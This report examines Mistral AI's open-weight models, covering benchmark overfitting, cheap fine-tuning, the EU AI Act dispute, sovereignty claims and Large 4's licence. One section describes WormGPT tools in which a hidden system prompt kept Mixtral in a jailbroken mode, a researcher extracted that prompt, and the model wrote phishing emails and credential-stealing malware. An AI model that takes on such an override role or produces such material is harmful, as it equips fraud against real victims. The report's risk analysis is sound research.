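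This reduces the leads in the company's two headline comparisons. Mistral 7B's lead over Llama 2 13B falls from 15.5 points to about 12, which is still large. Mixtral's lead over Llama 2 70B falls from 3.9 to 1.3, so most of its claimed advantage in school-level maths disappears. Zhang and colleagues stressed that overfitted models can still reason, and that Mistral's were among the strongest open models even on new problems. Leaked test questions are only one possible cause of overfitting. A developer might also have collected training data that resembled the test, or kept whichever version scored best on it. Outsiders cannot determine the cause without the training data.

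These comparisons are now out of date. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, on which Mixtral scores 113, Mistral 7B scores 103 and the best model scores 173. When Mixtral came out, it ranked 5th of the 33 models the group was tracking, and it now ranks 204th of 248. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Mixtral gets 31%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best model gets 97%.

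### Zephyr and the value of a base model

Mistral AI was more open about safety in December than it had been in September. It said in the announcement that developers could make Mixtral refuse certain requests by using a system prompt or training it further. It warned that without such a prompt, the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given". This met part of Röttger's complaint, since users now knew how the model would behave, but the company still published no safety tests and left safety work to others.

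Zephyr, Hugging Face's chat model, shows how little effort such further training took. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from the Mistral 7B base model and trained it in two stages:

1. The model learned to imitate about 200,000 conversations that GPT-3.5 had written.
2. It then learned from comparisons. For each of 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 had rated four answers from different models. The team paired the best answer with one of the other three and trained the model to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

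A training run usually took two to four hours on 16 data-centre graphics cards, and the team did not pay anyone to rate answers. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.84 for Mistral's own instruct version and 6.86 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size. But GPT-4 grades the MT-Bench answers, and Zephyr had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, which may have raised its score. On MMLU it scored 61%, against 70% for Llama 2 70B, and it was weak in maths and programming.

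Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they had aimed for helpfulness and had not considered safety. That fits the uneven results of the two Zephyr versions in the tests by Vidgen and colleagues. Someone who wants a more dangerous model can also train one at the same low cost.

Further training can add ability as well as change behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also tested Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained for mathematics. It solved 75.4% of the new GSM1k problems, twice as many as the base model, although it too had overfitted to the old ones.

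### A criminal tool built on Mixtral

The best-documented case of criminal use concerns "WormGPT", a name that sellers on hacking forums have given to various uncensored chatbots since 2023. In June 2025, CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reported on two of them. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, had obtained access to both and found that they would write phishing emails and password-stealing software. He then got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One tool, advertised in October 2024, had instructions to stay in "WormGPT mode" and not to answer as the standard Mixtral model. The other, advertised in February 2025, ran on Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with instructions to bypass its guardrails.

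Mistral had recommended the system prompt to make Mixtral safer, but here a seller used one for the opposite purpose. Such tools cost around €550 a year, and up to €5,000 for a private installation. Simonovich thought most people who paid such prices were after profit.

The damage done by the Mixtral tool is unknown. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025), an entry in a database that sorts news reports about AI, classes the case as an incident in which harm had already occurred. But CyberScoop described a product on sale and a researcher's tests of it, and named no victim. It also reported that American intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google did not think such tools greatly changed what state-backed hackers could do, though there was evidence that language models made some operations faster and larger.

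### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open models say a model's risk should be judged by what it adds to the means a wrongdoer already has. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the marginal risk, meaning the increase in harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. The paper's 25 authors included many academics, as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both had an interest in open models.

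*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' method. An analyst specifies the threat, establishes how large the risk is without open models, and looks at existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of the added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that in most cases past studies did not clearly assess the added risk. For instance, researchers might show that an open model gives dangerous information without checking whether the same information is easy to find online.

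The WormGPT case fits their argument well. A criminal who could not get the Mixtral-based tool could buy the Grok-based one, which did much the same, so Mixtral's release seems to have added little. One practical difference is that xAI can close the account of a seller who misuses Grok.

The argument is less convincing for some of the answers that alarmed Röttger, because a framework that counts only intentional misuse largely misses the harm they could do. Someone who asks a chatbot about methods of suicide is not a wrongdoer comparing tools. Although the information may be available elsewhere, it matters for that person whether the model refuses and suggests help, and Mistral's first instruct model often did not.

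The best reply to the argument is that nobody can undo a release. A comparison on release day covers only what people can do with the model then, but they may later find new uses for it or, as Math-Shepherd shows, make it much more capable. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) therefore called for more thorough risk assessments before open releases, including tests of how people could modify the model for misuse. It warned that the benefits of openness, which had clearly outweighed the risks in the past, might not continue to do so as models improved, though it did not claim that existing models were already too dangerous.

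Marginal risk also depends on the baseline, which changes with every release. When OpenAI assessed its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, it compared the model's dangerous abilities with those of three Chinese open-weight models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). This is a sensible way to judge one release, but if every developer compares its model with the last one to come out, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of a shared baseline and the habit of benchmarking against competitors among the field's unsolved problems.

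The added risk from misuse of Mistral 7B and Mixtral was probably small. Neither was close to GPT-4 in ability, the documented criminal use had an equivalent built on a closed model, and far better open models are now available. The evidence for this is thin, however, because a developer cannot monitor how people use weights it has released or trace abuse back to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Simonovich could identify Mixtral only because the tool's hidden instructions named it, and a more careful seller would have left the name out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

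## The EU AI Act and the claim of European sovereignty

When Mistral released its first models, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. One of the last questions to settle was whether the law should bind the developers of general models or only the companies that build applications on them. Mistral lobbied for rules on applications.

### The dispute over foundation models

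The European Commission's first proposal, from April 2021, sorted AI by its use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict duties, and a spam filter almost none. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many tasks. Its June 2023 text required them to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, even if they released a model under an open-source licence. In October the Spanish government, negotiating for the member states, proposed a compromise with stricter rules for only the most capable models.

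France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models at a meeting on 10 November, and the Parliament's side ended the meeting early. The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper, which Reuters reported on 18 November. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI, not from the technology itself.

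Mensch made much the same case on X that month. He compared models to programming languages such as C, which people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware but not the language. He also expected rules on applications to influence model developers indirectly, because companies that had to prove their products safe would choose models that were easy to control.

Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. He helped organise an open letter in June 2023 in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. O and Mensch both sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest, which O denied. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, said Mistral was defending its business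 and not the public interest.

Other critics objected to the argument itself. They thought the developer should answer for faults that arose in a model's training, because a small company that builds an application cannot repair them. The safety tests of Mistral 7B support this view, because the large gap between it and Llama 2 13B came from the developers' choices. Mensch's comparison with C is also flawed, because a programmer has to know how to write malware in C, whereas a model can supply some of that knowledge. But application makers did make Mistral's models safer, so rules for applications would have had some effect.

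The final talks began on 6 December and took about 36 hours over three days. Mistral posted the Mixtral link at 16:44 Brussels time on 8 December, while the negotiators were still at work, and they announced a deal shortly before midnight. The deal imposed binding duties on the developers of all general-purpose models and stricter ones on the developers of the most powerful, with an exemption for open-source releases. Mistral had lost the main argument but gained an exemption that the Parliament's text had ruled out. Three days later, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer invented.

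### What the Act requires of open-weight models

The final law calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models". Their developers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information about the model to companies that build on it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The other two apply to every general-purpose model.

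Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission (2025) offers a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties, with a separate safety chapter for systemic-risk models. In July 2025, Mistral announced that it would sign the code, and Mensch joined other executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act.

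Anyone who knows how much text a model was trained on can estimate its training compute, because training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a language model normally counts as general-purpose.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens needed for 10²³ operations | Training tokens needed for 10²⁵ operations |
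|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.24 billion | 2.3 trillion | 230 trillion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.9 billion | 1.3 trillion | 129 trillion |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 41 billion | 0.4 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 52 billion | 0.3 trillion | 32 trillion |

Mistral never said how many tokens it used to train its first two models. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, and Mistral 7B was rumoured to have used 8 trillion, so both Mistral models are probably general-purpose and certainly far below the systemic-risk threshold. Apache 2.0 meets the conditions for the exemption, which leaves the duties to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August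 2027 to comply. The guidelines do not require a developer to retrain an old model or recover information that no longer exists, but the developer has to explain the gaps.

The Act requires more openness about data than Mistral has offered for these two models, but it does not require moderation. Any safety duties fall on the companies that build applications with the models, as Mensch had wanted.

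Mistral's newer models are much closer to the threshold. Mistral lists Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without systemic risk, but has not published a token count that would let outsiders check this. Large 4 may well exceed the threshold. The company trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips, and if each sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, a realistic rate for this generation, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

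### Mistral Large and the Microsoft investment

On 26 February 2024, after the member states had approved the Act's text but before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral launched Mistral Large, its best model at the time, without releasing the weights. The same day, it announced a multi-year partnership with Microsoft that, according to the *Timeline of Mistral AI*, put its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft also invested €15 million.

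Some lawmakers who had negotiated the Act felt deceived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament, said the law had almost collapsed for the sake of "European champions", and that the story now looked like a front for American technology companies. Mensch answered on X that Mistral was still committed to open-weight models and asked for patience, since the company had only 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips. Mistral presented itself as independent and described its paid models as a way to finance research.

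The investment was too small to give Microsoft control. It came to less than 1% of Mistral's €2 billion valuation in December 2023, and Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that it had no grounds to investigate the partnership. Mistral's plan to sell closed models predated the investment. When the company announced Mixtral on 11 December 2023, it also offered a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its own servers.

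But that was three days after the deal on the Act, and lawmakers had spent the autumn hearing about a European, open alternative to the American companies. They had reason to feel misled about Mistral's direction, though less so about what it was asking for, since Mensch's proposal to regulate only applications would have helped closed models, including those of OpenAI and Google, as much as open ones. The exemption in the final text was narrower, and Mistral Large did not qualify for it.

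Mistral has switched between permissive and restrictive licences since then. Mixtral 8x22B came out under Apache 2.0 in April 2024, but Mistral Large 2, released three months later, had open weights that required a paid licence for commercial use. Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) was closed. In December 2025, Mistral announced Large 3 and three smaller models, all under Apache 2.0.

### Sovereignty and its dependencies

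Mistral asked European governments for room to grow in 2023, and by 2026 it was promoting its models to customers as a way to avoid depending on others. In July 2026 Mensch urged companies to avoid closed models, arguing that the providers keep their customers' data and compete with those customers. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, noted that this advice would steer companies towards Mistral. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that open weights let companies build cyber defences without fear that a supplier will suddenly withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, described Large 4 as a pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

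"Sovereignty" in this debate means the ability of a state or firm to run AI that no foreign supplier can withdraw or control. The claim is correct for the weights themselves, because neither Mistral nor any government can remotely switch off copies of Mixtral. This protection weakens with time, however, because a user who is cut off from new models is left with one that others soon overtake.

The argument also has little to do with Europe. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* (2026) defines sovereignty as a customer's control over its data, models, computing capacity and finished systems. A Chinese model with open weights can meet that definition just as well. Mistral in effect accepted this in August 2026, when it began to offer GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. A European developer adds the prospect of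 future models that are less subject to decisions in Beijing or Washington, and that prospect depends on chips, data centres and money.

Mistral uses Nvidia chips, so the United States could restrict its supply through export controls. Installed chips would keep working, but Mistral could not easily replace them or add more. Europe has leverage of its own because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce all the most advanced chips. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and received about 11% of the company. It is a powerful European shareholder, but it does not make chips and cannot replace Nvidia as a supplier.

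Mistral has made the most progress on data centres. In 2023 it relied on other companies' clouds. In March 2026 it raised $830 million for data centres near Paris and in Sweden, and it trained Large 4 in its own European facilities. Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets a target of up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030 and invites large companies to make multi-year commitments to buy some of it. Customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe, although Mistral reserves the right to make limited transfers to subcontractors elsewhere. For Large 4, it also promises a European service operated entirely by Mistral under European law.

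In July 2026 Microsoft, whose cloud Mistral had needed to reach customers in 2024, signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to rent part of this computing capacity from Mistral. An American customer cannot switch off a European data centre, but it could do serious damage by leaving if it provides much of the income that pays for the building.

Samsung Electronics, of South Korea, led the €3 billion funding round of September 2026 with the American firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish firm EQT manages. The round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. Luxembourg and the French state bank Bpifrance also took part, as did Nvidia, BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz and several other American investors. At that valuation, €3 billion buys at most about 14% of the company, split among all the investors, so no new investor gained control. Still, Mistral could hardly have raised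 this much from European investors alone, and it will need more money.

Mistral therefore offers real independence in running a model but only partial independence in making the next one. A closed American service offers its customers less, because the provider can end both.

### Large 4 and its licence

Mistral released Large 4 very differently from its 2023 models. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview through its own servers and promised the weights by the end of the month. Three days later, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that Mistral's documentation still listed both weights and licence as "Coming soon", although the announcement used the term "open-weight" six times. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, gave 27 October as the planned release date for the weights, which appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October.

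The preview was moderated, but Mistral wrote that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would meanwhile test the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". In 2023, Mistral had instead released an unmoderated model to everyone at once and left the testing to outsiders.

Mistral reports that the released version of Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, against 94% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 87% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The company also advertises that Large 4 will do security work that closed models decline, such as reproducing a known vulnerability before fixing it. This is useful to defenders, but attackers need the same skill. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the company said it had observed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, and that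 it would tighten the safeguards in the coming months. People who run their own copies will get these improvements only if they install a new version.

Large 4 also has a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified form of the permissive MIT licence. As Cornelißen explains, anyone may use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, commercially or not, but a business that sells "Model as a Service" needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. The term covers services that give outsiders hosted access to the model and let them largely control its inputs, settings or training data. A company may run Large 4 internally or build it into a fixed feature of a product. The licence does not define how much control is too much, so it is unclear whether the exception covers products in which customers can type whatever they like.

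Other developers have added similar terms. Brand and Lambert (2026) noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that leading Chinese companies were becoming more restrictive, while Google and Meta had switched to Apache 2.0.

| Model | Restriction on companies that host models for others |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Large 3 | None (Apache 2.0) |
| Large 4 | Separate licence, whatever the company's size |
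| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review by Z.ai if group revenue exceeds $10 billion a year |

Mistral's rule has no size threshold, so it applies to small European hosting companies too. This matters for sovereignty because few customers can run Large 4 themselves. Mistral 7B fits on one graphics card in a home computer, but the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's large data-centre chips. Most users will have to rent access, and Mistral now decides who may sell it to them, whereas any host in the world could sell access to Mixtral.

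The licence probably also disqualifies Large 4 from the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses. Large 3, whose weights remain under Apache 2.0, did not have this problem. But Mistral (2025) marked it as deprecated on 31 October 2026, two days after releasing Large 4's weights, and tells customers to use the newer model.

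### Large 4 and the Chinese models

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Its lead is narrow, and it does not extend to general ability.

| Test | Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks by text command) | 41% | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (quality of code changes) | 19.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.3% |
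| Cyber Index (finding and fixing security flaws) | 51% | 36% | 57% | 41% |
| Intelligence Index v5 (general ability) | 26 | 32 | 32 | not given |

The testing company Artificial Analysis compiles the two indexes. On the general one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, both more than twice Large 4's score. The preview had also trailed several Chinese open-weight models, though *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that it was the best model from outside the United States and China. The lead in coding was also short-lived, as Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, due within a week, scored 67% on Terminal-Bench.

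Large 4 does better on speed and cost. After the preview, LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the model's greatest weakness, but Mistral then roughly halved the price. Cornelißen puts its average cost at $2.06 per task on the general index, compared with $5.01 for GLM-5.3 and $0.60 for DeepSeek's model.

In December 2023 Mixtral was the highest-rated open-weight model on Chatbot Arena. In 2026 the most capable open-weight model is Chinese, so a European customer who buys from Mistral gives up some performance to have a European supplier.

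### The charge of "open-washing"

The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that rates how open AI models are, criticised Mistral on the day it released Large 3. Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of "open-washing", or passing off open weights as open source while keeping the training data secret. He noted that Mistral had recently signed a letter calling open data a European value, and argued that the company's fame draws attention away from models whose developers do publish their data, such as the Swiss Apertus. The index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records published weights and an Apache licence, but no information on the data for either stage of training.

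Liesenfeld also wrote that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data. That goes too far, since researchers measured Mixtral's overfitting by writing new test problems, although they could not find its cause. The complaint about the term "open source" is fair. Mistral wrote of "open-sourcing" its models when it announced Large 3, and Mensch used "open source" again for Large 4, according to *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026). The term is wrong for Large 4 even if one ignores the data, because the model's licence excludes a type of business, which an open-source licence may not do.

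Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* reached a similar result in December 2025 with a much more detailed method. It examines Mistral Medium 3, a closed model, and awards a point for each fact that the developer discloses. Mistral scored zero on each of the first 26 indicators, which cover the source, amount and filtering of training data, the hardware, and the computing power and energy used in training. Mistral has since published the number and type of chips for Large 3 and Large 4.

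Mistral still does not disclose its training data. Its help page, which the Stanford researchers quote, says "We do not communicate on our training datasets" and describes the datasets and training methods as proprietary. Under the AI Act, the company has less freedom to withhold this information than it had in 2023. Because Large 3 and Large 4 both came out after August 2025, the Act already requires Mistral to publish a summary of what it trained them on.
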